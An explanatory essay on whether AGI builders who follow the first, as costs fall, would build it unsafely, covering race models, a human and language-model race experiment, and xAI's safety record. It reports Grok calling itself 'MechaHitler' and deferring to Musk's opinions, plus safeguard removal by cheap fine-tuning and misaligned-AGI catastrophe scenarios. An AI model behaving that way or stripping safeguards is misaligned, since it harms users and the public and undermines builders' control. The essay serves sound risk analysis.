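# Who would build AGI once it is cheap, and why some would build it unsafely

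## The argument about later builders

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual work a person can do, including acting on its own over long tasks. Much of the writing on AI safety concerns the first group to build one, and whether that group can keep its system from becoming misaligned, that is, from pursuing aims its builders did not intend and would not endorse. The argument about later builders starts after that point. Suppose the first AGI turns out well. Other people will still want one of their own, the price will drop, and the first group's care does not rub off on the rest. The argument runs in five steps:

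1. Someone builds AGI.
2. The cost of building it again falls.
3. More companies, governments and individuals can therefore build it.
4. Some of them build it unsafely: they build or release it without the precautions that would make misalignment or catastrophic harm unlikely.
5. One such failure may be enough to cause a disaster that humanity cannot undo.

In this argument, a later builder is anyone who builds AGI after the first developer. The evidence is strongest for falling costs and weakest for the claim that a single failure would be enough. A reader could accept all of this and still doubt that there will ever be many builders.

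### Where the argument comes from

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave a blunt version of the argument in September 2021, in an online chat with anonymous guests. One guest asked whether his pessimism came from technical problems or from people's failure to coordinate. He said the problem was technical, since even a handful of cooperating projects had no way to stop somebody else from building AGI and killing everyone "3 months or 2 years later". In the scenario he sketched, Google's laboratory DeepMind would build AGI first, and another company, perhaps a cautious one, would follow about a year later. By the two-year mark, AGI would start to reach Facebook's AI researchers, home hobbyists, and intelligence agencies stealing the code from one another. When a guest objected that nobody wants a misaligned AGI, Yudkowsky replied that many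 builders would not believe they were making one and would expect something marvellous or profitable.

Four members of MIRI's Technical Governance Team have since applied this reasoning to policy in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next closest actor would probably catch up in a couple of years. Both estimates are of the time needed to match today's most capable systems. Scher and colleagues say they do not know how long it would take to get from there to superintelligence.

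These guesses can be compared with the record of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, and which are the easiest followers to measure. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes the score of each leading open-weight model and finds the first day on which a publicly available proprietary model had matched it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research institute Epoch AI, using a different index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. The lag is longer in some fields, such as hacking and other cyber abilities, where Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts it at six to seven months.

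So the short end of Yudkowsky's range looks about right, at least for well-funded companies. The real gap may be longer, because, as Raschka points out, the leading laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. None of these figures measures how quickly hobbyists catch up. To show that a rival company catches up in three months is a much weaker finding than to show that a hobbyist catches up in two years.

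Asya Bergal had already asked what would have to be true for the hobbyists to matter. Bergal (2020), in *AGI in a vulnerable world*, described a future in which very many people can build unsafe AGI before anyone can build the safe kind, and named the conditions that would make it likely:

- Safe AGI is considerably harder to build than unsafe AGI.
- Progress depends on software more than on the amount of computing a builder can buy.
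- The computing available to individuals grows quickly, and unsafe AGI is a more straightforward extension of existing techniques than safe AGI is.
- Organisations cannot keep software secret for long, either because their security is poor or because somebody is willing to go as far as extorting secrets from researchers.

Bergal extrapolated from the machine learning of the time, in which large organisations made most of the advances and smaller teams soon reproduced impressive results with far fewer resources. Bergal was tentative, and ended the essay by asking whether anyone should take the scenario seriously. The condition about quick followers has held up well since then, while the one about software has held up worst. Frontier development still takes thousands of chips, which is why Scher and colleagues can base a whole treaty on tracking them.

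Bergal's main scenario is worse than the one in the argument about later builders, because the unsafe systems come first. The argument matches a variant that Bergal describes in one sentence, in which somebody builds safe AGI first, but that AGI has too little advantage in defence to protect anyone from the unsafe AGIs that follow.

Oliver Sourbut, a computer scientist, argued in 2025 that the know-how has already spread. He thinks the range of designs worth trying has become narrow and that competent engineers everywhere can see roughly which designs those are, though he does not claim that anyone has the recipe. For keeping an AI coherent over a long task, for example, he lists half a dozen known techniques, including summarising earlier work, storing notes for the system to look up later, and handing parts of a plan to sub-programs. He suspects that some selection of these would be enough.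 The crudest method is to imitate evolution in a large simulated environment. The code for that would be simple, and the only thing missing is enough computing power, which is getting cheaper.

Sourbut offers his own experience as evidence, writing that by 2021 he had a good sense of a plausible path to general AI without ever having worked at the frontier. This is testimony after the fact, and people who saw a different path in 2021 have less reason to mention it. He also concedes that a range of designs is not a finished design, and that somebody must still pay for the experiments. The remaining claim is about followers, who can stop searching once one group has shown that an approach works. They then mainly lack the money for computing and the wish to build it.

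### Why costs fall

Part of the fall in cost comes from chips. The computing power per dollar of processors used in machine learning has doubled about every two years. The rest of the paragraph's cost reductions also reflect algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that need less computing to reach a given level of ability. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) combines the two effects. Better chips provide more computing per dollar and better algorithms get more performance from that computing, so the gains multiply. Training a program to recognise 93% of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. As knowledge spreads, people who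 did not pay for these advances also benefit from the savings. Sourbut's list of the ways it spreads starts with theft, leaks and deliberate releases, followed by training a new model on an existing model's answers and, further down, published papers, conference gossip and experts who change employers.

But whatever lets a small builder match last year's best result usually also helps the richest developers surpass it. Pilz and colleagues call the first the access effect and the second the performance effect, and conclude that the biggest spenders will tend to discover new abilities first and stay ahead while older ones spread. If they are right, by the time an amateur can train an AGI, some large company will have had one for years and will already have something stronger.

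The lead shrinks if extra computing stops adding much capability. A brief from the Initiative on the Digital Economy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, MIT IDE (2026), predicts that each additional dollar of training will add less, so "meek" models trained with modest resources will approach the best ones. But some algorithmic improvements favor builders with more computing. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* separates improvements that help at any scale from those that need a great deal of computing to deliver their full benefit. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is of the second kind. Its gain of 10 to 50 times appears at large scale, so a builder with a few machines would not get all of it.

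### What "cheap" can mean

Talk of AGI becoming cheap runs together three quite different purchases.

The most expensive way to build AGI is to train it from scratch, which means paying for the computing, the data and the failed attempts. Every price in the previous section is for this method, and it is the only one that a limit on chips directly restricts. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside monitored sites.

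Copying or altering a released or stolen model costs far less than building a new one, because someone else has already paid for the training. Developers train safeguards into their models, but further training can remove them. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of additional training made an open-weight model far more helpful with dangerous biological work.

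The third purchase is assembly. A programmer takes existing models unchanged and writes ordinary software that gives them a memory, a plan, tools, and a way to delegate work to more copies. Most of Sourbut's techniques for long tasks are of this type. The builder pays for the programmer's time and for running the models. Assembly produces AGI only if the underlying models are already close to it, so it doesn't help a builder if the leading developers keep their best systems to themselves.

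The number of builders in the argument's third step depends heavily on whether each of them has to train an AGI from scratch. If so, the number grows over years as training gets cheaper. But if one developer publishes an AGI's parameters, the number jumps within a day to include everyone who owns or can rent the machines to run it, and the falling cost of training hardly matters any more.

### Whether one failure is enough

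The number of builders matters because small risks add up. If each of 35 builders independently ran a 2% risk of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.98³⁵, or about 51%. Real builders' risks are not independent, because builders copy one another's methods and a sound or flawed technique can therefore protect or endanger many of them at once. The calculation also assumes that a single failure would spread to everyone, and critics have the strongest grounds to challenge that assumption.

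In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, replies to a well-known scenario in which a misaligned AI kills nearly everyone around 2030. He objects that the victims in such stories do not improve their defenses. If the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters by the same date. The performance effect supports this reply, because a late and careless builder would face defenders with better systems and more machines to run them on.

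Being ahead does not guarantee a defence, however. Pilz and colleagues observe that some abilities favour the attacker. For example, even an excellent model of proteins may fail to find a cure for a poison that a somewhat weaker model designed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that the same abilities can strengthen defences and speed up attacks, and that AI developers have limited incentives to pay for the defences. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* points out that an AI under its owners' control also has to stay within the law, because the owners are liable for what it does. It might therefore have no legal right to interfere with a dangerous project it finds on someone else's computers.

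Yudkowsky answers that the leader would need an AI powerful enough to stop every other project, and that nobody could align such a powerful system in the time available. The last step of the argument therefore depends on a further claim about how hard alignment is. Without that claim, it depends on the balance between attack and defence in a world nobody has seen, so we can conclude only that one failure may be enough.

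### Error, terror and five causes

Whether a later builder fails depends on the builder as well as the technology. The philosopher Torres complained that writers on human extinction had catalogued the dangerous tools but neglected the people who might use them. A tool does nothing until an agent uses it. *Agential Risks* (Torres, 2016) sorts agents by intention, separating those who would cause a catastrophe deliberately (terror) from those who would cause one by accident (error), though the harm can be identical.

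Torres thinks that far more people could cause a disaster by error than would do so on purpose. Torres imagines a doomsday button within reach of every person on Earth. To press it knowingly, a person would have to want everyone else dead and not care about surviving. That rules out nearly all governments and most terrorists, who want to change the world and go on living in it. Accidents require no such motive, and they happen to professionals too. A laboratory of the US Centers for Disease Control once contaminated a fairly harmless flu sample with a deadly strain of bird flu. Torres has no count of either group. Still, the reasoning applies fairly well to AGI, and it suggests that anyone looking only for people who intend harm would miss most of the unsafe builders.

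Error covers too much to be useful as a single heading. Unsafe building has five causes that are worth keeping apart:

- Haste: a company half a year behind its rivals cuts its safety tests from two months to two weeks.
- Incompetence: a small team retrains a copied model and wrecks its safeguards without noticing.
- Disbelief in the risk: a research director who thinks misaligned AI belongs in films will not pay for precautions against it.
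- Ideology: an open-source group releases a model with no restrictions because it holds that no truth should be off limits.
- Malice: the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, hoping to set off the apocalypse.

Haste, incompetence and disbelief lead to accidents, while malice leads to deliberate harm. Ideology can lead to either. Nielsen expects open-source groups and idealists to set different limits on acceptable knowledge from those in today's consumer products, and most such people do not want to harm anyone. A successionist, who thinks it would be good or at least acceptable for AI to replace humanity, might welcome an outcome that others call a catastrophe. The causes also combine, as when a director who does not believe in the danger has no reason to resist a rushed schedule.

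Three questions apply to any particular builder: whether it could build AGI, and in which of the three senses of "cheap"; whether it would want to; and whether the result would be unsafe, and through which of the five causes. A firm may be able to build AGI but have little reason to, because it can rent somebody else's by the month. Builders often meet some of these conditions but not others. Aum Shinrikyo had the motive but would have struggled with the engineering. A government with a large enough budget could build AGI, but it has strong reason to want one that obeys it.

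## Do competitors who fall behind take more risks? A model and an experiment

A later builder is by definition behind someone. Developers who are behind may skip precautions to catch up, as people who write about AI races often assume, but they may also give up. Fudenberg and Koh note in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) that economists have models of patent races in which a firm that sees its rival far ahead becomes discouraged. A developer who gives up endangers nobody, so the danger from later builders depends on when they hurry and when they quit, and on whether their reasons for hurrying remain after the first AGI is built.

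### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, set out the model that much of the later work extends. Several teams compete to build the first AI, on the assumption that it will be powerful enough to make finishing first very valuable. Four quantities describe the race:

- Capability, c, is how good a team is at building AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, with all values equally likely.
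- The safety level, s, is the team's own choice, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- Enmity, e, is how much a team minds losing. It values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. When e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and when e = 1 a rival's perfectly safe AI is as bad as a disaster.
- The upper limit μ sets how much skill matters compared with corner-cutting. Dropping all precautions adds at most 1 to a team's score, which is a lot if capabilities run from 0 to 0.5 and very little if they run from 0 to 10.

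The team with the highest c − s builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team picks the safety level that is best for it given what the others pick (a Nash equilibrium), and the result depends on what the teams know about one another.

Suppose no team knows any capability, even its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real state of AI research in 2013, when groups knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. All n teams then choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team trims its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to it and losing is worth (1 − e)s, a difference of es, so the expected gain is εes/μ. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now more likely by ε to end in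 disaster. The expected loss is ε/n. Teams stop trimming when the gain equals the loss, which gives

s = μ/(en),

or complete safety if that comes to more than 1. Doubling the number of teams halves the safety level.

Now let each team know its own capability, x, but nobody else's. The same balancing of gain against loss gives

s(x) = x/(en − e + 1),

again with a maximum of 1. Here the weaker team does take more risks. With e = 1 the formula shrinks to x/n, so in a race of two, a team with capability 1 chooses a safety level of 0.5 and a team with capability 0.4 chooses 0.2. In a race of five, the same two teams choose 0.2 and 0.08. A strong team will probably win whatever it does, so its own carelessness is likely to cost it something. A weak team seldom wins, and its safety level makes no difference when it loses, so it gives up little by being reckless.

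If everybody knows everybody's capability, only the gap Δ between the best team and the runner-up matters. To overtake, the runner-up has to set its safety lower than the leader's by at least Δ, which leaves it with an expected payoff of about s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety. Staying behind pays (1 − e)s. The leader can afford just enough precaution to make those two equal:

s = Δ/e.

With capabilities of 1 and 0.4 and full enmity (e = 1), the leader's safety is 0.6. If the runner-up's capability rises to 0.9, the leader's safety falls to 0.1. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), which generalises the model, gives the runner-up's safety in this situation as (1 − e)Δ/e, where Δ is the capability gap. At full enmity, this is zero however wide the gap.

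The formulas also give the overall chance of disaster. For e = 1 and μ = 2 it comes out as follows:

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge of the teams' capabilities makes the two-team race more dangerous, which Armstrong and colleagues call an information hazard. Adding teams usually increases the danger too. But when capability matters a great deal (μ = 10) and each team knows only its own, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%, because only weak teams take chances then and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

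### What the losers do

In this model, weaker teams add to the danger only by pushing the leader to take more risk. In equilibrium the most capable team always wins, whatever the teams know, and the losing teams build nothing. In the two-team example, the weaker team chooses a safety level of 0.2 but never builds its AI. The danger comes from the leader, which settles for a safety level of 0.5 because it has a competitor.

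That conclusion depends on the rule that the top score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck to the race, using a number they call decisiveness to set how reliably the better performance wins. Luck sometimes lets a careless laggard win, which makes the race less safe, but it also makes cutting corners a less reliable way to win, so both sides take more care. The second effect is larger in most of the cases they examine. A race in which progress depends on unpredictable discoveries would then be safer than one in which the side with more computing power reliably wins.

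The model's other limit, that the race ends with the first AI, matters more for later builders. Emery-Xu and colleagues come closest to fixing this, in a version where the loser's precautions count too. They were thinking of races with several risky tests, such as the failed American satellite launch of December 1957. If neither side knows its capability and enmity is at its maximum, making the loser's safety count as much as the winner's halves the precautions both sides take (unless those were already at the maximum), because each side now gets only part of the benefit of its own care and leaves the rest to the other. This supports the worry about careless followers, but both sides still race at the same time, so this version doesn't cover a builder who starts two years after the race ends.

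### When laggards give up

Whether a competitor that has fallen behind gambles depends on how far behind it is and how much it hates losing. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that can deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. A laggard that is only moderately hostile, or a long way behind, doesn't use the risky version unless it catches up. A hostile laggard that is fairly close uses it while still behind, so the shared danger falls if that laggard draws level and no longer has to gamble.

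Emery-Xu and colleagues give historical examples that fit this pattern. In the late 1950s Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of long-range missiles, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded with a crash programme. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4, so it had been acting like a desperate laggard while in the lead. By contrast, Argentina and Brazil were technically able to build nuclear weapons, knew exactly how far behind the nuclear powers they were, and decided against a race. North Korea, which had more hostile enemies, went ahead.

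The paper has roughly one example for each combination of secrecy and distance, so we can't tell from them how often the pattern holds. The nuclear cases are still the most relevant here, because the countries were deciding whether to build something that others already had; most decided not to.

### After somebody has won

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the only drawback of precautions is that they slow a team down, so a team with no competitors left would choose complete safety. If the prize for coming first were the only reason to hurry, later builders would be more careful than the first one, or wouldn't build at all.

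Some of the most alarming results in this literature depend on that prize. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region", a set of conditions in which firms deploy AGI as fast as they can even though they expect to lose by it on average. The region grows as the potential catastrophe gets worse. But the result applies to races in which the winner takes nearly everything, so a firm that has already lost such a race has little to gain by continuing.

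Other incentives remain. Fudenberg and Koh study two firms in a race with no finish line. Each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's, so another step forward always adds to its profit, whoever reached AGI first. If the danger is small compared with the profit, a firm keeps going whatever its rival does. If the danger is large, it would rather stop, provided its rival stops too. (Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said something like this at the World Economic Forum in January 2026.) This arrangement fails when firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped. It also fails if each firm thinks it too likely that the other will never stop, in which case both race until disaster. A reckless follower could therefore do damage without building anything dangerous, by giving a careful leader a reason not to slow down.

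Enmity also remains after a rival builds AGI, because a government that feared living under the rival's AGI still has just as much reason to fear it. Followers can Race one another for second place or for customers. They may also face a deadline. If the leader plans to use its AGI to stop every other project, as Yudkowsky thinks it would have to, the others must finish before it stops them.

*Racing to Ruin* assumes that disaster strikes when the most advanced firm crosses some unknown threshold, however close its rival is. A follower who repeats steps the leader has already survived therefore adds no risk, which conflicts with the whole argument about later builders. The assumption would be right if the danger came from reaching a certain level of technology at all. The argument about later builders holds only if the danger depends on how each builder does the work, so that a system one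 group handled safely could still be deadly in another group's hands. That seems closer to the truth for misaligned AI, because one developer's safeguards do not protect anyone else's system.

### People playing the race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a small version of the race. The game is based on an earlier simulation by Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, in which unsafe developers move faster but risk a setback that wipes out their winnings. When unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast and a large prize is close, the simulated developers would all do better by being safe if the setback risk were above 33%, but safe behaviour spreads among them only above 78%. Between those two levels, unsafe behaviour spreads even though it leaves everyone worse off.

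For the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han recruited people online and matched them in pairs, with each person playing a company. The main analysis covers 338 of them. In each round, both players chose either Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward 1.5. Unsafe also paid more in each round, 2.4 units against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. A race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was further along at the end won 100 units, and tied players split the prize. The winner could then lose everything, with a probability equal to the share of rounds in which they had played Unsafe multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. For example, under the 60% maximum, a winner who had played Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of ending with nothing.

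The two main preregistered predictions were that people would play Safe more often under the 90% maximum than under the 60% one, and that their general appetite for risk, measured with a separate gambling task, would predict their choices. Neither held up. Unsafe play was almost equally common at 60% and 90%. The researchers later added a 10% condition, which differed significantly from the other two. The test statistics suggest more Unsafe play when the risk was low, as one would expect, although a figure caption in the paper gives the opposite result.

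The design may explain part of that null result. Against a rival who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe move in a nine-round race wins the whole prize. That move carries a setback risk of about 7% when the maximum risk is 60% and 10% when it is 90%, so the two conditions are more alike than their maximums suggest.

"Falling behind drives unsafe development" is a strong title for mixed results from an exploratory analysis, in which the researchers looked for patterns after their planned tests had failed. Among players who had just played Safe against a Safe rival, each extra step of lead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of playing Unsafe. This was just significant (p = 0.048) in a regression that controlled for the player's first move, and not significant (p = 0.113) in one that didn't. Among players whose own last move was Unsafe, being ahead was associated with more Unsafe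 play. The association was also positive, though not significant, in simpler regressions that left out interactions between a player's lead and the previous moves.

The rival's last move was a better predictor. A player whose rival had just played Unsafe had nearly twice the odds of doing the same (p = 0.001 or 0.002, depending on the specification). But in the regression the researchers had planned in advance, which allows some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout, the estimate fell by more than half and just missed significance (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent retaliation may therefore be due to reckless players happening to be paired with each other.

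Another problem with applying the result to AI is that only winners and players who tied could suffer a setback. A player who was hopelessly behind could choose Unsafe in every remaining round and collect the higher payments without risk. Some people who were behind may therefore have played Unsafe because it was sensible, not because they feared losing. The game also leaves out harm to third parties, which is the concern with an unsafe AGI. The experiment is decent evidence that people match a reckless rival, but weak evidence that being behind makes them reckless.

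### Language models playing the same race

A month later, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had seven language models play the game (*Humans Are More Diverse*, 2026). They first reran the human regression on the public data and got almost exactly the published coefficients, so the results above don't come from a calculation error.

The models differed widely in how often they played Unsafe over the first five rounds. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano did so 17% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 22% and Claude Opus 5 33%. GPT-5.4-nano, at 54%, came closest to the human figure of 56%, and Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. Each model mostly stuck to a narrow style of play, whereas people differed widely from one another.

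Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five players, using only GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano. With no added instructions, GPT-5-nano took more risks when behind, playing Unsafe 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last. When the prompt described the company's executive as keen on risk, it instead played Unsafe more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%). The researchers suspect this is because Unsafe moves are faster, so players who make many of them tend to end up in front. The same effect could make the human results harder to interpret. GPT-5.4-nano played Unsafe about 85% of the time in every position unless the prompt changed its persona.

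These results are weak evidence about AI companies. When Pham and colleagues tested how well another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood the game, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time. That model is small, older and not one of the seven, but the test shows that a model can produce sensible-looking moves without keeping track of who is winning. The exercise is also a reason for caution about the human study, because an apparent effect of position can appear or disappear depending on a sentence in the instructions.

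### Why more money can mean more safety

A firm's carelessness can depend on its resources as well as its position in the race. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) shows that limiting firms' resources, a common proposal for slowing the race, can increase the risk of doom. In its model, each firm divides a limited budget between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of doom if it succeeds. Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts more of the total into speed, which raises the risk.

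Giving every firm a larger budget always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on the risk depends on how many firms there are. Below a critical number, AGI is worth reaching on average, and richer firms can put enough of the extra money into precautions to make the outcome safer. Above that number, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, and extra money increases the risk. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that they don't drop out because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part, so they may as well take part and hope to win. By the same logic, if one firm can convincingly commit to going slowly, its rivals should slow down too.

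This is another model of who gets to AGI first, and it assumes that firms care enough about catastrophe to spend money on preventing it. A company that doesn't believe in the danger would spend any extra budget on speed. For companies that do believe in it, the effect of new money depends on where it is invested. An investor who puts ten billion dollars into an existing laboratory may make a small field safer. If the same investor founds a new laboratory instead, the field gains a competitor, and all the others have a reason to shift spending from safety to speed.

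## xAI: a well-funded company trying to catch up

Elon Musk, who had helped start OpenAI, founded xAI in 2023 as what he said would be a safer alternative to it, according to a Reuters story in Claims Journal, *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). He had been calling AI a threat to human existence since 2014. So xAI began with a rich owner who said he believed in the danger, which is about as good a start as a later builder could hope for. Its safety record since then is poor, and that may be partly because it is behind.

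### Money and machines

xAI has tried to make up for its late start with computing power. In February 2026 Musk merged it into his rocket company, SpaceX, and talked of satellites that would run AI models in orbit. Sceptics had a plainer explanation, which Nolan (2026), in *X-odus*, reports: xAI needed huge sums for chips and electricity, and the merger was a way to get them. By June SpaceX was about to sell shares to the public in what Reuters called the largest such offering ever. Meanwhile, residents of a Mississippi suburb have sued over the noise of the power plant that supplies the company's data centres, as Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Sued Over Data Center Plant's 'Intrusive' Noises* describes. The company has changed its name twice since the merger and now goes by SpaceX Super Intelligence, but it was still xAI when it did most of the things its critics object to.

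All this has kept xAI close behind the leading AI companies. *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the company's September 2026 model beat Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on tests of legal work and chip design, but lost to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on chip design. It also did well for its price on a coding benchmark, though SpaceX owns the firm that wrote the benchmark. xAI could plausibly train an AGI from scratch, and it clearly wants to compete, but it is unclear whether it would build one safely.

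### Grok 4 and the missing report

In July 2025 xAI's chatbot, Grok, praised Adolf Hitler on Musk's social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised. The same month it released a stronger model, Grok 4, without a system card. Leading developers use these reports to set out what a new model can do, how they tested it and what dangers they found. *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) reported on 17 July that xAI had not replied when asked whether a card existed.

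xAI had promised better. In Seoul in May 2024 it had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which include being open about a model's capabilities and the results of risk assessments. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the omission "reckless" and a break with what other major laboratories do. Marks works for a competitor, and the competitors were not spotless, since Google and OpenAI had both released models before their system cards were ready. Still, a late report tells outsiders something, and xAI had given them nothing to read.

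Dan Hendrycks, a director of the Center for AI Safety who advised xAI, denied that the company had skipped testing. He said it had checked Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. xAI released the model without a public report, and the quality of its private tests is unknown.

After Grok 4's release, people found that when they asked it about Israel and Palestine, it looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. xAI said the model had reasoned that an AI has no opinions but that xAI had made it, so it searched for what xAI or Musk had said. When asked for its surname, it searched the web and found the MechaHitler joke. xAI rewrote the model's instructions and published the changes. These are small cases of an AI doing something its builders did not intend, and xAI fixed them quickly, but only after people were already using the product.

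### Images and departures

In December 2025 xAI gave all Grok users tools for making and editing images, according to a lawsuit described in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026). By January people were using them to turn photographs of real people into realistic sexual pictures, some of which appeared to show children. Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans. xAI limited the tools to paying customers. California's attorney general opened an investigation on 14 January and ordered the company to stop two days later (*California orders Musk's xAI to stop allowing fake sexualized images of minors*, Axios, 2026).

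Co-founders had been leaving xAI since 2024, and early in 2026 the departures sped up. On 10 February Jimmy Ba, a co-founder who led both research and safety, announced that he was leaving, a day after another co-founder, Tony Wu, did the same. Six of the twelve co-founders had then left or announced that they were leaving. At least six other researchers had left in the preceding weeks.

There is little evidence that these departures were a protest over safety. Nolan found the reasons unclear and mentioned reports of tension over the pace of product development. Of those who had left earlier, one had cited his health and another had started an investment firm. The link with safety was more explicit at the leading companies. Barrett (2026), in *AI safety shake-up*, reports that safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly resigned the same month with warnings about risk.

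### What Devin Kim alleges

The most detailed criticism by a former employee comes from Devin Kim, an engineer who joined xAI in 2024 and rose to a leadership position within months. On 9 June 2026 he sued xAI and SpaceX in a California court for wrongful dismissal. Kim says he repeatedly complained that the company neglected safety and that this neglect made it almost certain to break the law, whether by stirring up discrimination or by helping to spread weapons of mass destruction. According to the suit, Musk expected proper safety testing, but Kim's supervisor, Ba, ignored those instructions and rejected the safeguards Kim proposed. Kim says Ba fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present to the company's leaders on AI safety.

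Kim went further when he testified to the New York City Council on 16 October. According to *xAI Safety* (Kang, 2026), he said he had warned the company that Grok could help people make bombs and biological weapons. He said his boss replied that safety work was useless because AI would kill everyone anyway.

The company has said little in reply. Neither xAI nor SpaceX immediately responded when Reuters asked about the suit. At the council hearing, a SpaceX government relations manager said she did not know about the dismissal. The council's speaker later told reporters she believed the manager was lying. The speaker's claim is also an accusation, and a government relations manager may well not know why an engineer lost his job a year earlier.

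Kim's claims come from one side of a dispute over his dismissal, and he is seeking damages. He is now president of the Center for AI Safety, where Hendrycks, who defended xAI's testing in 2025, is a director. The two men's accounts are compatible, because a company can test whether its model would help someone build a weapon and then not act on the results.

If Kim's report of the conversation is accurate, his boss does not fit any of the five causes of unsafe building very well. Disbelief comes closest, but the boss believed in the danger and concluded that precautions were pointless. That reasoning is similar to the economists' reason for firms to stay in a dangerous race, which is that the catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part.

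### The second half of 2026

The company has since done more to prevent misuse. In July it sued a user whom it accused of making child abuse images with Grok. *Elon Musk's xAI sues user over allegedly creating child sexual abuse materials* (Maruf) describes the suit as one of the first of its kind. In September the company released Grok 4.7 with new safeguards. It says the model set records on two benchmarks that test whether a model blocks requests for help with malicious biology and hacking. The biology safeguards, at least, are close to what Kim says he had asked for.

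On 23 November Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies over the images under consumer protection law. Virginia alleges that the companies removed standard safeguards to push a "lagging product" to tens of millions of new users, and that Grok's instructions included "assume good intent". It also alleges that after the January changes people could still make the same images through a separate app and website. On 1 December New Mexico sued too, naming Musk personally. The state accuses the companies of ignoring years of warnings, according to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026).

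In response to the November suits, the company said that such material is abhorrent and that it promptly tightened its protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. So both sides agree that people used Grok to make these images, but they disagree about whether the company made that easy on purpose and whether it told the truth about stopping it.

### Haste or ideology

Virginia's complaint alleges that xAI dropped its safeguards to catch up because Grok was behind, which is close to what the race models predict. The reports of tension over pace also fit the models. The missing system card fits less well because, if Hendrycks is right, xAI had already done the testing, which is the slow part, and summarizing the results would have taken little time.

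In xAI's case, the ideology would be a belief that other chatbots refuse too much. The company advertised Grok from the outset as willing to answer "spicy questions" that most other systems reject. Haste does not explain this willingness, because an instruction to assume good intent takes as long to write as an instruction to be suspicious.

But a company can also make its chatbot permissive to attract customers. If it enters the market late, with a product no better than the leaders', it can offer what they refuse to sell. Virginia makes a related point about the restriction to paying users, which it says did not stop the abuse and simply made it profitable. On this reading, xAI's position in the race affected what it sold more than how fast it worked. The race models leave this out because, in them, a developer gains only speed by neglecting safety.

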